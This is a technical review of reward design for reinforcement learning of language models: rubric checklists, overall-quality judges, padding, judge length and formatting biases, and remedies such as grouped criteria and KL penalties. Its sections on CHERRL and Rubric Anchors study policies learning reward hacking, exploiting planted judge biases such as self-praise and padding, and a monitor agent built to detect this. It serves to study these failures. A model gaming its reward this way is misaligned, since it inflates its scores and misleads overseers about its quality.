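A pair of answers adds nothing to the loss once the better one scores at least one point higher. If the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 0.8 points above the correct refusal, the refusal's score from the rules must be at least 1.8 points higher than the harmful answer's to bring that pair's loss to zero. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

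The same procedure could set the weight of a quality score so that it discourages padding. Researchers would write a focused and a padded answer to each prompt, then fit the weights until the focused one ranked first. This would have a better basis than dividing the checklist's weight by its number of groups, but it would only ensure the right order for answers like the examples, and a policy in training soon writes different ones. Mu and colleagues suggest a related approach for essays, using rules to enforce specific guidelines and human preference data to cover qualities such as overall coherence, but they left it to future work.

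They trained versions of a medium-sized policy with part of the reward missing. The reward changes in the table apply only to safety-related prompts.

| Reward on safety prompts | Refusals in the ideal style | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rules only | 74.4% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Both, fitted weights | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
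| Both, hand-set weights | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Both, hand-set weights times ten | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The paper's table of raw results seems to have the headings of the last two columns swapped. The order here fits its text.)

Adding the helpfulness model to the rules raised the share of safe requests answered from 91.3% to 93.7%. Each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the gain could be noise. The test may also understate what the model contributes, because the policy still trained on helpfulness scores for all its ordinary prompts. The rules for safe requests also included the broad statement that the response is complete and accurate.

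The largest grader had the most trouble with that broad statement, judging it correctly 82.9% of the time, against an average of 93.6% over all statements. Another statement was about whether a refusal contains anything beyond the refusal itself, which is a simple kind of padding. The largest grader judged this correctly 88.8% of the time, but two smaller ones were right only 8.2% and 10.1% of the time, far worse than guessing. A mixture that uses a weak judge could therefore reward padding instead of penalizing it.

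Rules can also correct a quality model. Mu and colleagues trained a second reward model on data that included human rankings of answers to safety prompts, and a policy trained on it refused about a quarter of safe requests. Adding the rules cut that to 8%. A policy trained on an earlier version of that reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the human rankings, which contained too few examples of refusals of safe requests that were rated badly. Safety data made up only 1% of the earlier model's training set, and nobody noticed the gap until after a training run.

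### Nominal weight and real influence

Multiplying the hand-set rule weights by ten raised the share of ideal refusals from 2.9% to 67.5%. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so a rule weight of 1 may be large or negligible compared with them. Rescaling both scores to between 0 and 1 only partly solves this, because GRPO responds to score differences within a group of answers.

Suppose four answers, ordered from shortest to longest, have checklist scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60, and a quality model gives slightly higher scores to the shorter ones: 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70. Averaging the two scores gives 0.56, 0.605, 0.605 and 0.65. The longest answer still scores highest by a clear margin because the quality scores vary only a tenth as much as the checklist scores. The quality score would need about 91% of the weight to cancel the checklist's effect on the ranking.

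One alternative is to turn each score into a GRPO advantage first and then average the advantages:

$$A_i=\tfrac12\,A_i^{\text{checklist}}+\tfrac12\,A_i^{\text{quality}}$$

In the example, the two preferences now cancel exactly. LongWriter-Zero, a 2025 project on very long texts, averages advantages for length, writing quality and format in this way. But a quality model may give nearly equal scores because the answers are equally good, or equally padded. The formula then magnifies small random differences in these scores until they count as much as the checklist.

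### Mixed rewards for creative writing

In the clearest test of a quality term, Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (*RLMR*, 2025) trained several models on creative writing prompts with GRPO. Their quality score came from a writing reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, turned each prompt's explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a fixed opening line, into a checklist. Qwen then gave each answer a verdict $V$, which was 1 if the answer met every requirement and 0 otherwise.

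The simplest of their mixtures is the mean of the two, after rescaling:

$$R(x,y)=\tfrac12\,q(x,y)+\tfrac12\,V(x,y)$$

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. On WritingBench, Claude Sonnet 4 scores each answer on five criteria written for the prompt. On WriteEval, Claude Opus 4 compares each answer with the one human experts picked as the best of six from strong models, so even a good small model rarely wins. ComplexBench and IFEval test instruction following.

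| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Checklist verdict only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Writing model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Mean of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

(For the writing model alone, the paper's text gives a WritingBench score of 6.35 instead of 7.05.)

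Training on the checklist verdict alone made the writing worse, with WriteEval wins falling from the untrained model's 35 out of 890 to 11. Adding the quality score raised wins to 57, but the model lost all of its 9-point gain on ComplexBench. IFEval rose slightly.

This is a controlled comparison, and the improvement in writing is large. But it is only weak evidence about padding, because an all-or-nothing verdict gives no extra reward for additions once an answer meets every requirement. Many of the requirements also limit the text instead of asking for more content. The policy trained on the verdict alone probably wrote badly for some reason other than padding answers to satisfy criteria, such as meeting the constraints and neglecting everything else.

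In these experiments, the pressure to write longer answers came from the quality model. When it was the only reward, the average answer grew past 1,400 tokens, the writing score rose and the IFEval score fell. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking and say their full method kept length under control. Adding such a model to a checklist that already rewards length may therefore create a second incentive to write more.

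Training on a fixed mixture can still produce formulaic text, as one of their examples shows. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the first and last sentences of the body word for word. The policy trained on the writing model alone produced a warm letter but left out the required opening, and it received 3 points. The policy trained on the mean included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic, and it received 2 points.

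### A penalty that adjusts to the group

RLMR replaces the mean with a penalty. An answer that meets every requirement keeps its writing score, and one that breaks any loses $\delta$, which the training code computes afresh for each group:

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ the number that break a requirement, $r_{\max}$ the highest writing score among those $k$, and $\gamma$ a safety margin. The penalty is set so that the highest-scoring of the $k$ answers ends up at least $\gamma$ below the group's new average, which gives all $k$ a negative advantage. In the paper's example, three answers score 19 in total, and the only one that breaks a requirement scores 8. With $\gamma=1$ the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers that answer's score to 4, one point below the new average of 5.

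The formula fails when every answer is an offender, because $n-k$ is then zero. Liao and colleagues discard such groups, along with groups where all the scores are very high or very low, and draw new prompts. Without this filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench and won 9.3% of WriteEval comparisons. If the run trained on the mean also had no filtering, most of RLMR's lead on WritingBench came from the filtering, not the penalty.

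Human readers compared answers to 200 WriteEval prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of the time against the writing model alone and 33.5% against the mean. Ties were possible, so a win rate below half does not mean readers preferred the other policy. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. These comparisons did not include the policy trained on the checklist verdict alone, so they don't measure how much readers valued the quality term.

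The same formula could work with the roles exchanged, so that the checklist supplies the score and a quality model determines which answers to penalize. In the earlier example, four answers met 10, 12, 14 and 16 criteria. Only the 10-criterion answer passed the overall item, yet the 16-criterion answer got an advantage of +0.84. With $\gamma=1$, the formula sets the penalty at (64 + 4 − 52)/1 = 16. Subtracting it from the three failing answers gives adjusted scores of 10, −4, −2 and 0, and advantages of +1.67, −0.93, −0.56 and −0.19.

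GRPO would then discourage all three padded answers, although it would discourage the most padded one least. The method would still depend on the quality model being right. A focused answer that the quality model wrongly failed would get a negative advantage however well it scored on the checklist. If every answer were padded, the method would discard every group. Liao and colleagues did not try this version.

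### Rubric Anchors and its defences

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. It uses more than 10,000 rubrics. Its reward has no separate preference model, and the rubrics themselves include broad judgments of quality. One rubric, for a plain narrative style, has just three dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5, and measures success by whether the response "feels right".

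The researchers start from a weighted sum and then depart from it in several ways, which they describe in words. Two of them could be written together as

$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,f_k\bigl(r_k(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $r_k$ is the score on dimension $k$. The function $f_k$ flattens out at high scores, so doing even better on one dimension earns less and less. The veto $v$ is 0 if the answer fails a critical dimension and 1 otherwise, like the gate discussed earlier. The system can also reward or penalize particular combinations of scores, and stretch the differences between the best answers.

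Flattening could reduce the reward for padding if one dimension measured completeness, because the twentieth fact would add less to the score than the second. It would not reduce that reward on a checklist of separate yes-or-no criteria, because each criterion is its own dimension and already has only two levels.

The veto is part of a defence that Huang and colleagues built after the policy in their first training runs quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits into recurring patterns and wrote a rubric to detect them, which they applied in all later stages. They report that the sudden jumps in reward subsided and that they could train for longer.

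This is a developer's account of a change made between stages, and it doesn't compare two runs that differ only in the defence. The method also starts from failures people have already seen, whereas an overall-quality judgment is supposed to catch unlisted ones, though less precisely.

The trained model, Rubicon-preview, improved on its base, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by an average of 5.2 points over seven benchmarks, including 4.1 and 4.5 points on two writing tests. Everything in the training changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the broad style rubrics, the veto or the choice of data. Huang and colleagues also say that the rubrics reduced the model's "AI-like" and didactic tone, and they give sample answers to illustrate this. One sample, written for the plain narrative rubric, is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and begins with an alpine wind that stops whispering.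 Some readers would find that ornate, though the rubric asks for short, plain sentences.

The developers also report side effects. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 1.9 points, although its scores on two other such tests improved. They observed a "seesaw effect" when they trained on strict constraints and open-ended creativity together, and split the training into two stages to reduce it. They say the model keeps its general abilities, and its average on reasoning tests held steady. But the model card from inclusionAI, which released the model, shows a fall from 63.8 to 59.4 on the coding test LiveCodeBench and from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond, partly offset by a gain in competition mathematics.

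*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports independent tests of Rubicon-preview, which showed a clear gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares whole answers, but losses on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench. The paper's proposed alternative, a reward that combines prompt-specific rubrics with program-checked constraints and also has no preference model, improved the same base model on every benchmark tested. This suggests that program-checked constraints can protect instruction following.

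### Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a self-critique system to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model it released in 2025. Kimi's announcement distinguishes tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and competition coding, from tasks such as writing a research report. According to a summary by Guo (2025), the first kind earns a pass-or-fail reward, while a critic model grades subjective qualities on the second. This amounts to choosing a reward by task instead of adding two scores:

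$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}t(x,y)&\text{if a program can check the task}\\ c(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the test result and $c$ is the critic's grade. With this arrangement, a policy can't make up for a failed test by writing well, but a research report has no second score to limit the reward for whatever the critic happens to grade highly.

According to Guo, Moonshot's safeguard is to require that the critic first judge accurately on tasks with checkable answers. This should exclude critics that can't recognize errors. It gives less assurance that the critic will favor focused answers, since a critic can identify which of two programs runs correctly and still rate the longer of two reports higher.

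Kimi K2 and Rubicon-preview show that developers can build broad quality judgments into the training of large, capable models. Their benchmark scores also depend on the data, the base model and the rest of the training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the quality judgment. Tencent's comparison measures that effect, but only for creative writing with an all-or-nothing checklist.

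## Length and style biases of overall judgments under optimization

An overall judgment is also a proxy, so a policy can learn to exploit it as it exploits the checklist. If the judge favours long or heavily formatted answers, both parts of the reward will encourage padding. Both scores would then rise during training, which developers might take as a sign that the answers were improving.

The bias toward length in overall judgments is older than checklist rewards. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that reward models favour longer answers. In the same year, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a length-corrected win rate for AlpacaEval, whose judge had the same preference.

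Even a slight preference for length could matter under GRPO, because it decides the outcome when the sampled answers are otherwise tied. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text, by changing things that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers or their emotional tone. In four of the tests, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. A graded score would pass such a shift on to the policy, whereas a yes-or-no item would not.

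### How biased current judges are

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 50, the answers had identical content, but one used markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other used plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to 1.

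| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts and may be chance. The larger scores are less likely to be. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

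These judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found almost none. Every score was below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. The paper warns against generalizing from this result because it used one judging prompt and one way of measuring length. Its scores are also on a different scale from Soumik's. GPT-4o-mini had the largest score, and several of the checklist experiments used it to compute rewards.

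*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that weak judges did worse. It tested eight judges on questions where the worse answer is superficially appealing. When the researchers added fixed, harmless padding, the bias score was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. This matters because training rewards usually come from cheaper judges.

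The newest judges may instead be biased against padding. Lukassen and colleagues took 500 questions with two correct answers each, one deliberately less clear, and padded the clearer one. They told the judges to ignore length. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, switched to the less clear answer often enough to count as biased. The study's threshold for bias was at least five more changes per 100 prompts than occur when the same prompt is sent twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding.

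Some of this "bias" is desirable in an overall-quality item, which is meant to penalize padding. The judge is wrong only if the padded answer was still better than the unclear one, and nobody asked human readers which they preferred.

Despite their other improvements, newer judges reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as the judges from 2024 did, and often stopped preferring the better answer when it included either. A policy can learn to avoid a tone as easily as it can learn to write more, so a judge that penalizes padding could still shape the style of answers in ways that readers don't care about.

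### Planting a bias and training on it

Audits measure judges on fixed answers. To see what happens when a policy trains against a biased judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment in which they know the bias because they put it there. They added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

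$$R_{\text{biased}}=R_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen surface feature and 0 otherwise. The main runs set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes the bonus a third of the maximum reward. An overall item also makes up a third of the maximum reward when the checklist has two groups of criteria, so the setup resembles an overall item whose judge checks only for a surface feature.

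The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following (VerInstruct) and on medical questions (HealthBench), with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The biased reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

The researchers considered exploitation to have started when both the average gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of the highest-scoring answers containing the feature reached set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common result as the onset. The gap can't exceed 0.5, so by this definition exploitation starts when the policy collects about a fifth of the available bonus.

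| Task | Planted preference | Onset (training step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

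The odds ratio helps explain why some biases took much longer to find. It compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means successful answers had the feature more often. On both tasks, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature already accompanies successful answers, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon produces it often enough to discover the bonus.

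None of the planted biases was a preference for length, but by the same reasoning, a model would probably learn to exploit one quickly during training. Longer answers tend to meet more checklist criteria, so length would probably have an odds ratio above 1 from the start.

Once the policy had found a bias, exploitation usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers. Qwen3-4B was also worse at writing this format, succeeding in 66% of trials when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Language models can easily write longer answers, which is another reason to expect a length bias to spread quickly.

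Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered scores on other tests. The HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus but rose to 47.4 with the clean reward. The IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the bonus but rose to 33.3 with the clean reward.

A comparison of whole answers did not show the second of those declines. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, above the untrained model's 10.3 and the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge happens to favor the habits the policy learned. If so, adding that judge's verdict to the reward would not have discouraged those habits.

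In the two runs where the policy did not exploit the judge's bias, the features were blessing phrases in instruction following and the three-part format in medicine. The researchers think both were too rare in the policy's answers for training to find them within the run. A judge's bias can therefore go unexploited, at least for a while.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the onset of a shortcut without seeing the clean reward or the bonus. It reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training log, compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut and searches for the step at which it became common. The better of two versions came within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. It was 82 steps late in the three-part format run, but still inside the reference range. Simpler monitors that examined samples from each step separately missed three of the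 six cases.

Such an agent would find length harder to judge than self-praise. A sudden increase in self-praise has no legitimate explanation, but answers can also grow because they contain more of what the user needs. The agent could easily find the training step at which answers started to grow, but it would then have to decide whether the extra text was worth reading, and judges disagree about that.

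### Two judges and 300 pairs of science answers

The split over science in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a clear example. The table counts the verdicts of the paper's two rubric-free judges comparing the untrained model with the policy trained on the summed reward. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

| Judge | Preferred the trained policy | Preferred the untrained model | Tied or inconsistent |
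|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 262 | 3 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 15 | 151 | 134 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the same answers on the study's four general criteria. In the pairs where it preferred the trained policy's answer, that answer met the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's answer. The judge could therefore detect the redundancy, but still preferred the more redundant answers overall.

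The comparison prompt listed four criteria for judges to consider in order: whether an answer addresses the question, suits the asker, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's separate verdicts, training made answers only one percentage point more likely to address the question and 14 to 18 points less likely to suit the asker. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this judge's preference for the trained model's answers to their completeness, which apparently outweighed the extra length.

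It may have been right. The questions, from ResearchQA, call for surveys of scientific literature, and someone who wants a survey may welcome a long one. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free panel preferred the untrained model in science, but its prompt explicitly penalized padding and its questions came from other sources as well.

Whichever judge is right, the choice between them would matter a great deal in training. A reward that included DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall preference would have encouraged these long science answers, while one that included GPT-5.6-luna's would have discouraged them. The choice of question would also matter. Overall preference and redundancy could both be called "a judgment of the whole answer", but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, asking about overall preference would have favoured padding, while asking only about redundancy would have discouraged it.

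### An overall item that penalized additions

In the medical experiment, the overall item was biased against added detail. The table shows how often the training judge marked the item unmet on the edited answers.

| Version of the answer | Item marked unmet |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased, same content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
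| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

In the experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the overall-quality item penalized additions, whether bad or merely unnecessary, and overlooked an omission. This fits the results better than the paper's conclusion that the item acts on length and not on errors. That conclusion holds for the deleted sentence, which affected the verdict barely more than a harmless paraphrase did. But the inserted recommendation was also an error, and the judge failed those answers almost as often as the ones with extra rubric terms. The recommendation also made the answer longer, so the experiment can't show how much of the judge's reaction was to the advice itself.

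The researchers then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to review a sample of the unmet verdicts. It labeled 52.0% of those on the original answers unwarranted, and 67.3% of those on answers changed only by adding detail.

If the sample is representative, the judge failed about 26% of the original answers for good reason (48.0% of 54.0%) and about 27% of the answers with added detail (32.7% of 81.7%). So almost all of the increase in failures was unwarranted, at least according to the second judge. The review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many bad answers the item passed.

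The item nevertheless raised appropriateness in training, possibly because it penalized detail too heavily and so offset the checklist's excessive reward for detail. If so, the improvement depended on a flaw in the judge, and a more accurate judge might penalize name-dropping less. The result would also be hard to transfer, because another judge could be lenient about detail.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

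A small calculation shows what two biased scores do together. Suppose that one more paragraph of padding changes the checklist score by $a$ and the overall score by $b$. If the overall score makes up a share $\lambda$ of the reward, the paragraph changes the reward by

$$(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,b$$

Suppose padding raises the checklist score by 2 points ($a=+2$) and lowers the overall score by 3 ($b=-3$). The two effects cancel when the overall score's share of the reward is $\lambda=0.4$. Padding still earns reward if the share is smaller and loses reward if it is larger. A larger share may also penalize useful paragraphs if the judge can't tell them from padding.

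If the judge rewards padding slightly, say $b=+1$, the total incentive to pad stays above +1 for every $\lambda$ below 1, so the overall score weakens the incentive without removing it. This may help little under GRPO, because when answers differ only in padding, the longest still gets the highest advantage. If the judge rewards padding more than the checklist does, with $b=+5$, the mixture at $\lambda=0.4$ gives +3.2, which is worse than the checklist alone.

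When two scores err in opposite directions, their errors cancel only for the kind of addition that causes them. The medical item, for example, seems to have discouraged name-dropping more than length. A policy in training will move towards additions that raise both scores, or that raise one without changing the other. If one score rewards bare names and the other penalises them, but both reward markdown, using them together gives no protection against needless headings.

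Some evidence suggests that checklist verdicts and overall verdicts err in opposite directions. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with their panel, the mistakes on single criteria were mostly lenient. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of medical cases and wrongly denied one in 6.8%, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% in science. The overall item in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was too strict. The same model judged both the item and the checklist in that study, so using one model for both scores doesn't by itself make their errors run in the same direction.

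Other evidence also suggests that different models make the same errors when they answer the same question. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt led judges to change their verdicts, and the estimates for typed decision models and ordinary language-model judges correlated at 0.95. They also cite Rao and Callison-Burch's study of rubric grading, in which language models repeated about 96% of the wrong verdicts that one decision model was most confident about. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

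This limits what developers can gain by adding more judges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* explains this with a simple model. In the model, if five judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time when their votes are independent, but only 82% of the time when the votes have a correlation of 0.5.

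The paper's example is less persuasive, because a judge that is wrong more often than right wouldn't benefit from voting even if its errors were independent. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, a jury of three votes 47.5%, and a jury of five 48.2%.

### Whether training has tested the objection

The medical experiment can't show what happens when the overall judge scores long answers higher, because its judge penalized additions. The length penalty could also have hidden a bias toward length in the longest answers. The researchers did not report how often the trained policy's answers passed the overall-quality item, so we don't know whether the policy learned to write long answers that passed it.

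The runs may also have been too short. They lasted 300 steps, while in CHERRL the policy started to exploit the self-praise bonus only after 460 steps or more. Steps in different studies aren't directly comparable, but Mahmoud and colleagues also saw a late decline. When they trained on medical checklists with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. That run had no overall item, so it shows only that a reward can seem to work for the first few hundred steps and then stop helping.

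CHERRL trained for longer and with a strong enough bias, and it supports the general claim that a policy will exploit a judge's preferences. But it planted an artificial preference with a fixed bonus. A real overall judge scores substance as well as style, and its preference for length may weaken or reverse once answers become very long.

A direct test would train on the same checklist with two versions of the overall item, one graded by a judge that prefers longer answers and the other by a judge that penalizes padding. It would omit the length penalty and continue for several hundred steps after the item's pass rate levelled off, with human readers comparing answers during training. Science would be a good domain to start with because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna already disagree there. If the objection is correct, adding DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall preference to the reward should make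 science answers even longer than training on the checklist alone does.

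## How other remedies compare

An overall item relies on the judge to decide whether an answer is focused. Other remedies leave that judgment out of the reward and instead change how criteria combine, how far the policy may move from its starting point, or what the criteria ask for. The natural comparison for them is the medical run, where adding the item to the sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2.

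### Criteria that count only together

The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recommends, ProRubric, keeps the checklist's requirements but pays for them in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and planning tests. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph that includes a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing whatever else the answer contains. The reward is then

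$$R_{\text{group}}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k\,(1-h_k)\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. The verdict $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty criterion means avoiding the fault. The term $h_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies. One unmet criterion makes the product zero, so the group earns nothing. The training code never multiplies these verdicts, because the judge reads the paragraph and returns one yes or no for the whole group.

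The 32 criteria for the car-accident question become four groups, with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The group with the largest weight covers possible causes, and it fails if the answer offers only harmless explanations, leaves out how pain in one region can come from another, or states a definite diagnosis. Any one of these mistakes removes 118/233 of the reward, or 51%.

Suppose a group has five equal criteria and the policy meets each of the other four half the time, independently. Meeting the fifth adds an average of $0.5^4$, or 6%, of the group's weight, compared with 20% if the criteria were summed. If the policy meets the others 90% of the time, the fifth adds 66%. Grouping therefore gives little reward for isolated fragments and much more for completing a nearly finished group.

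This should discourage scattered name-dropping, but a model can still lengthen an answer to complete the groups. None of the failure clauses in the car-accident rubric penalizes excess material. One fails an answer that omits CT scans of both regions, and another fails an answer that ends without a summary. The instructions for writing the groups don't call for a penalty on padding either.

In medicine, grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the 4B model's appropriateness score to 34.9. Rewriting the groups with failure clauses brought the score to 36.8, and removing most of those clauses lowered it to 34.5. Individual runs ranged from 31.9 to 38.8 with the original wording and from 34.5 to 39.8 with the rewritten groups and failure clauses, so the benefit of rewriting is uncertain. Grouping helped about as much as the overall item did, and using both raised the score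 to 43.1.

Answers averaged 9,800 characters with the full method, still more than three times the untrained model's length. In the editing experiment, naming an item raised the grouped reward by only 2.2 points, 6% of the gain from adding correct but unrequested substance. This implies that added substance gained about 37 points, compared with 22.7 under the summed reward. Grouping thus seems to have reduced the reward for hollow additions but increased it for substantial ones, which may be why answers stayed long.

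Judges without a rubric gave conflicting results on whether the grouped policy was better than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the grouped policy in about two thirds of decided medical comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over the summed-reward policy even more often, 94% of the time. When both trained policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the grouped policy over the summed one in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

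Grouping also worked outside medicine. Training on the sum had lowered scores on the four general criteria by 7.1 points in dialogue and 11.2 in science. With grouping, they fell by 0.3 and 3.7 points. Grouping without rewriting helped much less in science, which suggests that the new wording matters more when criteria require reasoning.

Grouping requires one round of rewriting per prompt and loses some breadth. On ResearchQA's literature-survey questions, the grouped 4B policy scored lower than the summed one (61.1 against 62.9) because it sometimes left out niche cases.

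### Limits, weights and a penalty for drifting

The same study tested simpler changes to the medical training. One run halved the maximum answer length. Another tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a negative weight to criteria that rewarded needless tests.

Other runs added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

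| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Summed, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Grouped, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
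| Grouped, KL penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Lowering the length limit made answers much shorter but hardly more appropriate. Changing the weights made them neither much shorter nor more appropriate. Each criterion still earned its own reward, and only 13.5% of the criteria received triple weight.

With the summed reward, a weak KL penalty lowered coverage without shortening answers. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 without a penalty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty helps only by stopping the policy from learning.

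That conclusion fits the summed reward better than the grouped one. With grouping and a penalty of 0.01, the policy gained 3.9 points of coverage over the untrained model, lost 6.1 points of appropriateness and wrote 4,900 characters. It scored higher on appropriateness than any run with the overall item and wrote about half as much, but those runs covered more. GPT-5.6-luna also scored this combination higher (28.5) than grouping with the overall item (22.6), though lower than the untrained model (33.7).

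The study did not test a KL penalty together with the overall item. The two might work well together, because a policy kept near its starting point should still write some focused answers for the item to reward.

### Copying good answers

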